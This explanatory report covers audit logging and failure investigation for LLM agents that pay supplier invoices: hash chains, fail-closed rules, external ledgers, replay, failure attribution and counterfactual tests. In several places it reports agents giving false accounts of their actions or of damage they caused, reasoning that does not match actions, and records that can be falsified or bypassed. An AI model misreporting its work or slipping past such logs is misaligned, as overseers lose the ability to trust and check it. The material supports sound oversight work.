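Permissions cannot stop every wrong payment, so a company also needs an audit log, a record of actions and decisions that someone else can check to find out what happened. The log should come from sources that an auditor has reason to trust.

### What one record should contain

Suppose the agent has requested a payment of €4,200 under the policy described earlier, and a person has approved it because the amount is above €1,000. The record could look like this:

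| Field | Entry for this payment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Number and time** | Record 4813, 3 December 2026, 10:21:04 | Puts events in order |
| **Acting identity** | Invoice agent, under its own account | Distinguishes the agent from people and scripts |
| **Authority** | Accounts-payable workflow, authorised by the finance manager | Shows on whose behalf the agent acted |
| **Versions** | Exact model version, prompt 14, policy 7 | Helps staff find other invoices processed in the same way |
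| **Information supplied** | Fingerprints of the full prompt and the invoice PDF, with both texts in separate storage | Establishes what the model was working from |
| **Tool call and arguments** | Pay supplier 118 €4,200.00 for invoice 2291, to the account ending 4471 | Preserves the exact request |
| **Policy decision** | Approval required, amount above €1,000 | Shows which rule applied |
| **Approval** | M. Silva, 10:20:31, for this supplier, amount and account | Identifies who is responsible for the decision |
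| **Value before the change** | Invoice unpaid | Gives staff the earlier state if they have to reverse the payment |
| **Result** | Bank accepted the transfer at 10:21:09 (record 4814) | Distinguishes a completed payment from an attempt |
| **Preceding step** | Record 4790, the confirmed match with order 5530 | Leads back to the reason for the payment |

The result has its own number because the system stores the rest of the record before it pays and adds the result afterwards.

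Companies often have the information needed to investigate an LLM's output, but not in one place. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model version, prompt and settings were in use that day, and who had approved them. In many organisations, they would have to search configuration files, software release logs and old emails.

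The record should point to the text the model received, not just the template for it, because the harness may have shortened the history. Saved model and tool responses also make it possible to replay the run.

Audit logs can easily omit the arguments of an agent's action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines a September draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the agent requested a payment, but not to whom or for how much.

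### Integrity, completeness and accuracy

An audit log needs three separate qualities:

- **Integrity** means that nobody has altered the records since the system wrote them. A log loses it if someone later changes €4,200 to €2,400.
- **Completeness** means that every relevant action has a record. A log lacks it if one payment went out without leaving an entry.
- **Accuracy** means that events happened as recorded. A record lacks it if it gives the account ending 4471 but the money went elsewhere.

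A log can have any one of these without the others. Zhao and colleagues point out that an international auditing standard makes a similar distinction between occurrence (recorded events really happened) and completeness (every event has a record), and that auditors test completeness by starting from an independent source. For payments, staff can look in the log for each transfer on the bank statement. They should then look on the statement for each payment in the log, comparing the amount and account as they go.

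### How a hash chain works

A hash chain protects integrity by using a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, any change to the text gives a different value, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same value.

1. The log starts with a fixed value, *h*₀.
2. The software joins *h*₀ to the first record, *e*₁, and hashes the two together to get *h*₁.
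3. It joins *h*₁ to the second record and hashes them to get *h*₂, and so on.
4. To check the log, a verifier repeats the calculation and compares the results with the stored hashes.

In general, with ‖ meaning "joined to":

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

A toy version shows what this can detect. Let each hash be the remainder after dividing (3 × the previous hash + the amount) by 101, starting from 0. Three payments then give:

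| Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| **€900** | 900 divided by 101 | 92 |
| **€4,200** | (3 × 92 + 4,200) divided by 101 | 32 |
| **€310** | (3 × 32 + 310) divided by 101 | 2 |

If someone changes the second amount to €2,400, the verifier detects it because the second hash should be 50, but the log still has 32. The verifier also detects if someone deletes the second record, because the hash for the €310 payment should then be 81, but the log still has 2.

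If the software had never recorded the €4,200 payment, it would have calculated 92 for the first payment and 81 for the €310 payment, and a verifier would get the same values. Losing the newest record is just as hard to notice, because the remaining hashes, 92 and 32, are still correct.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed that a log can pass hash-chain verification even when the harness has written false records to it. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming agent, and then made its harness falsify records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

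Someone who controls the whole log can change a record and then recalculate every later hash. To guard against this, the company can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. A rewritten chain would no longer match the auditor's copy, although records added since the last copy would remain unprotected.

Numbering records can reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which components outside the agent number every event that passes through them. If records 4813 and 4815 exist but 4814 does not, a record is missing. An action that bypasses these components gets no number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence.

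### No action without a stored record

Under the fail-closed rule, no action proceeds until its record is in durable storage. For a payment, the software checks the policy, writes its decision to the log and waits for the database to confirm that the entry is on disk before allowing the payment. If it cannot store the record, it refuses the request.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) reports a test of this rule on a system that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes and freezes, a cut network connection and full storage. In 70 runs, five of them without a fault, the system received 155,946 requests and returned 125,112 decisions, all of which were in the log.

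Shaw then repeated the database crash with a setting that reports data as saved before they reach the disk. Over five runs, the system lost seven decisions that it had already sent out, and every hash chain still passed verification. The rule therefore depends on a database setting that an administrator might change for speed.

The server spent 29 milliseconds on each decision, and storing the record took 13 of them, or about 45 per cent. One customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second before delays became long. At that rate, a company that handles 200 invoices a day, with 20 decisions for each, would get its 4,000 decisions in just over a minute. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to each exchange with the database, the rate fell to about one decision per second. The same company could still finish in about an hour, but that rate would be too slow for a business with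 thousands of agents.

The more serious objection is that a fault in the log stops the business. During most of the faults in Shaw's tests, the system refused nearly every request, and a full disk stopped work just as a crash did. The system recovered within five seconds of the repair, but a real repair could take hours, and no payments would go out during that time.

This is usually acceptable for supplier payments. Most invoices can wait a few hours, and the company can process urgent ones manually, with two people signing a separate record. It would be much less acceptable in a hospital, where a delayed message about a test result could harm a patient.

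The alternative is to fail open, letting the action proceed and storing a marker on the agent's own computer to show that the usual record is missing. When Shaw crashed the database in a separate test, 62 calls ran this way and each left a marker, while 199 calls under the fail-closed rule stopped. A company can choose a rule for each tool, for example refusing payments but still letting the agent read purchase orders when the usual record can't be saved. It should check the product's default, which was to fail open in the system Shaw tested.

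Even a complete log of decisions doesn't show which actions were completed. In Shaw's fault runs, 287 recorded decisions never reached the program that had requested them, and 4,548 arrived after its two-second deadline. An auditor therefore can't assume that a payment marked "allowed" was made. If record 4813 has no result, staff should ask the bank whether the money left the account, and nobody should retry the payment until the bank has answered.

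These results come from one laptop, and Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it. He did not test power cuts or an administrator who deletes records. The rule covers only actions that pass through the system, so an agent with a second route to the bank could still pay without a record.

### Records from outside the agent

In most agent systems, the harness both carries out the actions and writes the log. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

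Records can omit actions without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the original reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model were missing tool calls, though each record looked complete.

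Reading a log more carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues made one careful change in each of 115 records and showed both versions, separately, to AI models and human reviewers. One model identified 49 per cent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the originals. Another identified 85 per cent but wrongly suspected 42 per cent of the originals. Human reviewers, deciding by majority vote of three, identified 37 per cent and wrongly suspected 10 per cent.

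The researchers also recorded what passed between the harness and the model in a ledger kept outside the harness. Software compared this ledger with the harness's record, treating entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the record as inventions. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the software found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

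An agent's own account needs the same kind of comparison. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a record in which an agent states why it took each step and what it concluded. Three independent interceptors log the agent's calls to tool servers, shell commands and file changes. The agent can read these logs but not change them. After the session, a program checks for unreported actions, reported actions that never took place and arguments that differ. In one case, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn.

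The program then gives the agent's account a fidelity score between 0 and 1. A high score can hide a serious error. An account that is right about 19 of 20 calls is 95 per cent correct, but the call it gets wrong may be the payment. The company should therefore investigate every mismatch that involves a payment. The interceptors also cannot confirm the agent's stated reasons, which it may have produced after making the calls, so the log should label those reasons as the agent's own statements.

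A company can start with the records that its bank, payment system and mail server already keep, which the agent cannot edit. The team that runs the agent should not be able to edit them either.

### Checking a claim against the records

Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can check a company's claim to its auditor that "a person approves every large payment" until the company has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A checkable version would be "Under policy 7, an authorised person approved the supplier, amount and account for every payment above €1,000 that the agent requested in December, before the money left."

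Agents add three conditions to ordinary audit practice:

1. **Independent coverage.** A source outside the agent has to show every relevant action. The bank statement can do this for payments.
2. **Approval of the exact arguments.** A separate system has to record who approved which supplier, amount and account. A click on "OK" in the agent's chat window is not enough, because the agent's own software records it.
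3. **Completeness checked separately from integrity.** A valid hash chain or signature does not count as evidence that nothing is missing.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the first condition is necessary by comparing two versions of December. In one, the agent requested two large payments, and both were approved. In the other, it also made a third large payment without approval and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must reach the same verdict. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

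It takes much less evidence to disprove the claim that an agent makes only approved payments than to support it. One payment on the bank statement with no matching approval is enough, if the agent made the payment and the approval log is complete. If the company has lost an hour of that log, a missing approval from that hour does not show that the payment was unapproved. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the lost log as a separate failure. Their examples are invented, and they have not yet tested the method.

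### Provenance graphs

A list of records in time order can be hard to use when many invoices are in progress at once. A provenance graph connects them by how they relate. In the version defined by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, the nodes are pieces of information (such as a document or an amount) and steps (such as a tool call). Each link has a type. For the €4,200 payment, some of the links would be:

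- the reading step **used** the invoice PDF;
- the reading step **produced** the amount of €4,200;
- the matching script **checked** that amount against order 5530;
- the confirmed match **supports** the payment.

An auditor can start from the payment and follow the links back to the PDF. Staff can also follow the links forwards, so if they discover that an account number in the supplier record was wrong, they can find every payment that used it without going through all the invoices.

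The link types matter because something can influence a decision without justifying it. An email that says "URGENT" may lead an agent to process an invoice first, but it is not evidence that the company owes the money. If the graph has only one kind of link, the email and the purchase order look equally relevant.

Software can create many of these links automatically when each record refers to the preceding one, but other links require interpretation. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that copies an agent's session records unchanged, then uses a second AI agent to group them and link them in a graph. A reviewer can trace every part of the graph back to the original records to check whether the second agent has misread them.

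### What agent logs usually lack

Agent logs usually show what an agent did more clearly than whether it was allowed to do it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, found that logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timing, but less often include permissions, reasoning and the connections between cooperating agents. Most logging also runs inside the agent's own software, and few systems combine it with outside records.

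Each source lacks information the other has. For example, the harness can record which task a tool call belonged to, while a payment system may receive only an account name and an amount. Their records are easy to match if every system stores the same identifier for the same action. Without a shared identifier, an auditor may be unable to tell which task a payment belonged to.

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, found few reports of tamper-protected logs. Both surveys cover published research, so they do not show how many companies have these gaps. But the 16 frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, which include products in use, had the same weakness.

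### Record-keeping duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after its sale and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. As Zhao and colleagues note, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company can have the required logging and still be unable to show who approved a payment.

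Providers, the companies that develop or market a system, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must also keep them for at least six months under Article 26(6), according to the appliedAI Institute. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use may have the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Financial institutions that are providers must keep the logs with their financial-services documentation.

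These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July, postponed them:

| High-risk system | Earlier date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **AI in regulated products covered by Annex I** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

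The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems has appeared, which covers quality management. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European logging standard was still awaiting approval at the end of September.

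According to the compliance software company Modulos, systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

An agent that screens job applicants probably falls within the high-risk categories, but one that only pays suppliers' invoices probably doesn't. Tax and accounting rules may still require the company to keep records of those payments, often for much longer than six months.

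### Privacy and data minimisation

Detailed logs can conflict with data protection law. An invoice may contain a self-employed supplier's home address and bank details, and an agent looking for a missing order may read emails about an employee's illness. A log that stores full prompts would copy all of this, and an independent second log might copy it again. EU law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary.

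Article 19 of the AI Act allows exceptions to the six-month minimum for keeping logs, particularly under data protection law. An organisation therefore has to decide which information it needs, for what purpose and for how long, and be able to explain its choice.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record hold only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on access and storage time. To check that someone approved a payment, an auditor needs the supplier, amount, account, approver and time, but not the emails the agent read. The company can store the full prompts separately, let fewer people read them and delete them sooner. It should remove passwords and access keys before storing anything.

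Separate storage also prevents deletion from breaking the hash chain. The company can delete a prompt and keep the chain valid if the chain covers only the prompt's hash, whereas nobody could verify the entry after deletion if the chain covered the prompt itself. Sardianos and colleagues propose keeping such hashes longer than the content. If a supplier later produces a copy of a deleted invoice file, the company can hash the copy and check whether it is identical to the original.

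A hash can sometimes reveal the data it was made from. Someone looking for a bank account number could hash likely numbers until one matches the recorded hash. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value secret and deletes it together with the number.

If prompts are deleted, an investigator can no longer see what the model was working from. A reasonable compromise is to keep full prompts for a few months, when most errors are discovered, and to keep those connected with an open dispute for longer. For high-risk systems, the company would have to check whether the prompts are among the logs it must keep for at least six months.

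## Finding out why an agent went wrong

Suppose a supplier bills a company €900 for an order that never arrived. The invoice has no order number, so the agent searches for the order and proposes a different one, from the same supplier and for the same amount, whose goods did arrive. A clerk confirms the match and the company pays. When the buyer complains a week later, the company has to find out what happened, which step caused the wrong payment, and why the model chose that order. Each question needs its own kind of evidence:

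| Question | Evidence for a script | Evidence for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened?** | The code and the input data | Records of prompts, tool calls, results and approvals |
| **Which step caused it?** | The line of code that produced the wrong value | Tests that change one step and run the rest again |
| **Why did it take that step?** | The condition in the code | No direct evidence; tests can show what influenced the choice |

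If a script had matched the invoice by supplier and amount alone, a programmer could find the line responsible and work out which other invoices it would mismatch. An agent's choice comes from the model's learned numbers, which nobody can read like a program. A script also often stops with an error message where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. The effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

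### Replaying the run

Replay rebuilds a past run from recorded responses, without asking the model again. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a system that does this for teams of agents:

1. While the agents work, the software records every model request and response, every tool call and result, and their order.
2. It stores these with the task, the starting state and the settings.
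3. For a replay, an investigator restarts the harness from the same starting state.
4. Each time the harness calls the model or a tool, the replay software compares the request with the next one on record.
5. If the two match, it returns the recorded response. If they differ, it stops.

The investigator can stop the replay before any step and see what was in the model's prompt. For the €900 invoice, this would show which orders and emails the search had returned by then.

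Replay is faithful only under four conditions:

- The task, code, settings and starting state are the same as in the original run.
- The software around the model behaves the same way whenever it receives the same inputs.
- The record includes everything that affected the run, including scheduling decisions, such as which of two agents went first.
- The replay software returns a response only for a matching request at the same point in the run.

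A harness that reads today's date from the computer's clock breaks the second condition, unless the date is on record too.

Replay does not recreate side effects. When the harness receives the recorded answer "supplier record updated", nothing changes in the supplier database. This makes replay safe, but if the investigator then lets the agent continue live, the agent will find the old record. The company therefore needs a copy of the database as it was at that point in the original run.

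The replay system in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) has a strict mode, which reports the first difference from the recorded run, and a permissive mode, which calls the model again whenever a request has changed. Investigators should use the strict mode, because the permissive mode can mix new answers with old ones. Nakajima stresses that the replay is deterministic but the agent is not.

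Running an agent again may not reproduce its original failure. Luan and colleagues tried to reproduce 536 failures on web tasks at temperature zero. Restarting the task produced the same failure in 67.97 per cent of attempts. Replaying the run up to the failing step and continuing live from there raised this to 80.78 per cent. The replayed steps were exact every time, but the model and the websites could still respond differently afterwards. In one case, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

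Successful runs were no more stable. When the researchers repeated 54 of them three times each, 85 of the 162 repetitions failed. A successful rerun also doesn't prove that the fault is fixed. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never found the data, but in a rerun they gave the expected answer, 30 per cent, by relying on general weather patterns.

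Replay can help test a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays a recorded model response but runs the repaired tool live. Chawla and Koul tried this on six constructed incidents, including a payment in the wrong currency and one to a substituted account. The tests failed every faulty tool and passed every repaired one. When they also replayed the tool's old result, the repaired code never ran, so the test could not detect the repair. The model calls were simulated, so the study shows that the method works in principle, but not how well it works with a real model.

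### Why organised records matter

A replay requires finding the right files first. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 44 records from a system whose agents write and test trading strategies. In 28 of the records, the researchers had changed a strategy's code after its approval. A language model acting as auditor had to find the evidence. Software then repeated each strategy's tests and reconstructed the decision on whether the system could accept the strategy.

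| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| **Files with descriptive names, links and an index** | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| **The same files without these** | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| **Only the final files** | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The zero in the second row partly reflects the rules of the test. The auditor had only 12 lookups per record, and only the organised version let it fetch several kinds of file in one lookup. A replay also failed if any required file was missing. With more time, an auditor might have succeeded with the unorganised files, but the final files alone did not contain enough information. The software reused the saved verdict of the model that had reviewed each strategy, so the test does not show that this model would reach the same verdict again.

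### Naming the responsible agent and step

A replay shows what happened, but someone still has to work out where it went wrong. Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Researchers usually have a language model read the record and measure its success in two ways:

- **Agent accuracy** is the share of failures for which it names the responsible agent.
- **Step accuracy** is the share for which it names the exact step.

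If the search agent made the mistake at step 6 and the model names that agent but gives step 9, the answer counts towards agent accuracy but not step accuracy. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77 per cent of a set of long runs but the right step in only 6.90 per cent.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step that caused a failure. Three experts took about 84 hours to label its 184 failures, marking the decisive error in each, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best results in 2025 were 53.5 per cent accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent in identifying the step.

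Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several, although their percentages suggest that they used only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. Two newer benchmarks are harder. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, present TraceElephant, with 220 failures and a way to rerun them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failures in much longer runs. The table gives the results with the highest step accuracy on each full test set:

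| Test | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Who&When, short runs (about 9 steps)** | 65.1% | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| **Who&When, long runs (about 29 steps)** | 78.6% | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| **TraceElephant** | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| **LongRCA Bench (about 156 steps)** | 51.1% | 24.1% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |

The LongRCA result comes from a method that first collects suspicious steps, then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. On a 200-run subset, the method reached 30.0 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5 per cent with Kimi K3, both stronger models. Its accuracy in naming the agent at fault is less impressive than it looks, because always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would score 40.3 per cent.

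A company that stores only its agent's outputs makes failures harder to investigate. On TraceElephant, a model identified the faulty step 17 per cent of the time when it had only the agents' outputs, and 30 per cent when it also had their inputs and a description of the system. Rerunning suspected steps added another three percentage points.

High scores can also come from accidental clues. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is nearly perfect on the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro, a later benchmark with planted errors. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of that benchmark's runs in which the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100 per cent, then lost between 31 and 99 points when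 the researchers added reasoning after the error.

The position of the error can also be a clue. In the customer-service runs studied in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), always choosing the last step as the error matched the labels 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Most of those agents had given up, and the labels placed the failure at the step where they did. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

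A company can use an attribution tool to decide which steps to inspect first. It should test the tool on its own invoices with planted errors before relying on it, and should not treat the tool's answer as proof.

### Why experts disagree about the step

Human labels are uncertain as well. In LongRCA Bench, two people who labelled the same run chose the same step only 40.3 per cent of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) found that experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. AI models disagree too. Three of them labelled 1,496 failures for *ReCast* (2026) and were unanimous on 766.

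*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In five, one agent had given a poor instruction and another had carried it out badly. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems.

Even the rules for assigning blame differ. Suppose a model misreads €1,500 as €7,500, and a second agent fails to check the amount against the PDF as it should. LongRCA Bench would attribute the failure to the reading step, because the error began there and was never corrected. TraceElephant would attribute it to the checking step, because the payment could still have been stopped there. Both answers are reasonable, since the first is useful to whoever wants to improve the reading and the second to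 whoever is responsible for the check.

Listing all the steps that contributed to the failure is therefore often more useful, as *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) does in its labels. In the €900 case, the list would include the agent's wrong proposal and the clerk's confirmation. It would also include the approval screen if the screen did not show which orders had been delivered.

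### Changing one step and running the rest again

A counterfactual test asks what would have happened if one step had been different. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a version for agents:

1. Replay the run up to the suspected step.
2. Change something there, such as a tool result, the earlier conversation or the agent's action.
3. Let the agent finish the task, and repeat this many times.
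4. Compare how often it fails with and without the change.

The estimated effect is the difference between two failure rates:

effect = *p*(unchanged) − *p*(changed)

A single successful run after a change proves little because the agent might have succeeded anyway, so the company also needs a group of runs without the change for comparison. Tests can also be inconclusive. Ma and colleagues' DoVer system, which edits a suspected step and reruns the task, confirmed or refuted only 30 to 60 per cent of its hypotheses about what had gone wrong.

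The simplest test has the model repeat a step without any other change, but this can make harmless steps look responsible. Suppose the agent chose the wrong order at step 6. If it starts again from step 2, it also repeats the choice at step 6, so the failure rate may fall even though step 2 was fine. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still clearly lowers the failure rate. Repeating a step after step 6 no longer helps, so step 6 is the likely point of failure.

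Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. The company would have avoided the €900 payment if either the agent had proposed the right order or the clerk had rejected the wrong one. Correcting either mistake prevents the whole loss, so adding up the two effects would count the loss twice. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Each mistake in the payment example would receive half the responsibility. In an artificial example with two such steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91.

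Shah tested the method only with simulated tools. A company should likewise use a test copy of its systems.

### A test with 20 runs per arm

In the €900 case, the replay shows that the agent found an old email in which the buyer mentioned the wrong order. Staff suspect this email misled the model. They also wonder whether it mattered that the wrong order came first in the search results.

They restore the order database to its state on the day of the search and use the same model version. They then run three groups, or arms, of 20 runs each, all starting just after the search. One arm is unchanged, one leaves out the email, and one moves the wrong order to the end of the list. These results are invented for illustration:

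| Arm | Wrong order proposed | Reduction compared with the unchanged arm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 14 of 20 (70%) | | |
| **Without the email** | 5 of 20 (25%) | 45 points | 14 to 66 points |
| **Wrong order listed last** | 11 of 20 (55%) | 15 points | −14 to 41 points |

The test supports the suspicion about the email. The email's effect could be modest or very large, but the interval excludes zero. The agent still chose the wrong order in a quarter of the runs without the email, so the email isn't the whole explanation.

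The result for the list order is inconclusive, because moving the wrong order might help a lot, make no difference or even do harm. If staff did 100 runs per arm and got the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 2 and 28 points, and they could conclude that the list order probably matters too.

A rare mistake may not appear in 20 unchanged runs. The original error may then have been chance, and 20 runs are too few to show what made it more likely. Testing many possible causes can also produce false positives. If staff test 20 changes that have no effect, about one will probably seem to have an effect by chance, so they should repeat any important finding with new runs.

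### The agent's reasoning as evidence

Many agents write down some reasoning before they act, and this text can help investigators find an error. In Xu and Gao's tests, three models located the faulty step in 56 to 59 per cent of runs when they could read the agent's reasoning, and in only 11 to 15 per cent when they could not. Part of this benefit may arise because the errors were artificial and left recognisable traces in the text.

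An agent's reasoning may not match what it did. In 466 of the 536 failures that Luan and colleagues studied, the plan, the action and the outcome were inconsistent. The UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

An agent's later explanation of its actions is weaker evidence. If a clerk asks, "Why did you choose this order?", the model reads whatever remains of the conversation and writes a plausible answer. It has no record of the calculations behind its earlier choice, and the answer may come from a newer version of the model. Agents also sometimes give false accounts of damage they caused.

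A model's answer can leave out information that is present in its internal activity. When Zheng and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to name the failing step in the short Who&When runs, it was right at most 14.29 per cent of the time, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity was right 47.62 per cent of the time. Such a classifier needs labelled failures and access to the model's internals, and customers who rent a model usually don't have that access.

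Investigators should use the agent's reasoning to find possible causes, then test them. If the agent wrote that it relied on the buyer's email, they can check that the email was in its prompt, then rerun the task without it. If removing the email makes no difference, the stated reason probably wasn't important. An email that the agent never mentioned may still have affected its choice.

### An investigation procedure

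1. Save the records, the model version and a copy of the affected data before anyone repairs the system or runs the agent again.
2. Establish what happened from the bank, payment and approval records, and compare them with the agent's log.
3. Replay the run in strict mode. If it stops, find out whether a response is missing or the software has changed.
4. List every step where a different action would have prevented the loss, including those by people and scripts.
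5. Check the scripts and permissions first, because staff can read them directly.
6. For the remaining steps, use the agent's reasoning and an attribution tool to suggest possible causes.
7. Decide how many runs to make and how large an effect would matter, then test each likely cause against unchanged runs.
8. Repeat any positive result, and report all the causes it supports.

Staff should stop and write "cause not established" if:

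- the records lack the prompt or a result that the suspected step depended on;
- they cannot restore the data or the model version for a fair test;
- the error hardly ever returns in the unchanged runs;
- the confidence interval still includes zero after the planned number of runs.

They should still report what they know. In the €900 case, the records show that the agent proposed the wrong order and the clerk confirmed it. The tests are evidence that the old email was one cause. It is still unknown why the agent gave the email more weight than the missing delivery, but the company can already use a script to check that invoiced goods have arrived before it pays.

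## Holding back and reversing an agent's actions

By the time staff learn that an old email misled the agent, the €900 has left the company's account. They can correct the ledger in a minute, but only the supplier can return the money. An organisation can prepare for such mistakes by staging an agent's actions, which means holding their effects in a temporary area until they pass a check. It can also prepare a reversing action for each effect it lets through.

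### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them:

- **No effect.** The action changes nothing outside the agent. Reading a file is an example.
- **Fully reversible.** Another action restores exactly the earlier state, as when an agent deletes a file it has just created.
- **Offset by compensation.** Nothing restores the earlier state, but a further action makes the result acceptable, such as a correction to an email or the cancellation of a ticket for a fee.
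- **Irreversible.** No compensation exists, or it costs too much. Their examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

They argue that a better model cannot change an action's class, since no amount of planning will unsend an email. The organisation has to change the tools or put the irreversible steps later. For the invoice workflow, the classes could look like this:

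| Step | Class | Reversing action | Data it needs | Deadline | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read the invoice** | No effect | None | None | None | The agent has seen the contents |
| **Match it to an order** | No effect until a person confirms the match, then fully reversible | Remove the match | Invoice and order numbers | Before the payment script uses the match | A log entry |
| **Update the supplier record** | Fully reversible | Restore the old value | The old value and the one the agent wrote | Before another payment or letter uses the new value | A log entry |
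| **Post to the ledger** | Offset by compensation | Post an opposite entry | Number, amount and accounts of the first entry | Before the books for the period close | Both entries |
| **Release the payment (bank has not sent it)** | Fully reversible | Cancel the request | The bank's reference | The bank's cut-off time | A cancelled request |
| **Release the payment (bank has sent it)** | Offset by compensation if the recipient cooperates, otherwise irreversible | Ask for a refund or deduct the amount from the next invoice | Reference, amount, recipient and proof of the mistake | Before the recipient moves the money | Delay, fees or the whole loss |
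| **Notify the supplier** | Offset by compensation | Send a correction | The message and its recipients | Before the supplier acts on it | The supplier has read the message |

The payment has two rows because its class depends on time and on who received the money. An honest supplier will probably return €900 or deduct it from the next bill, but a fraudster will not. Cut-off times differ between banks and types of payment, so the company has to ask its bank and add the answer to the table.

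Reading cannot always be classed as having "no effect". Zhai and colleagues treat what an agent has read as harmless because the software can always cut it from the model's context. That works for an outdated price. But Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent cannot unread a secret, and cutting a password from the context does not help if the agent has already copied it into a message.

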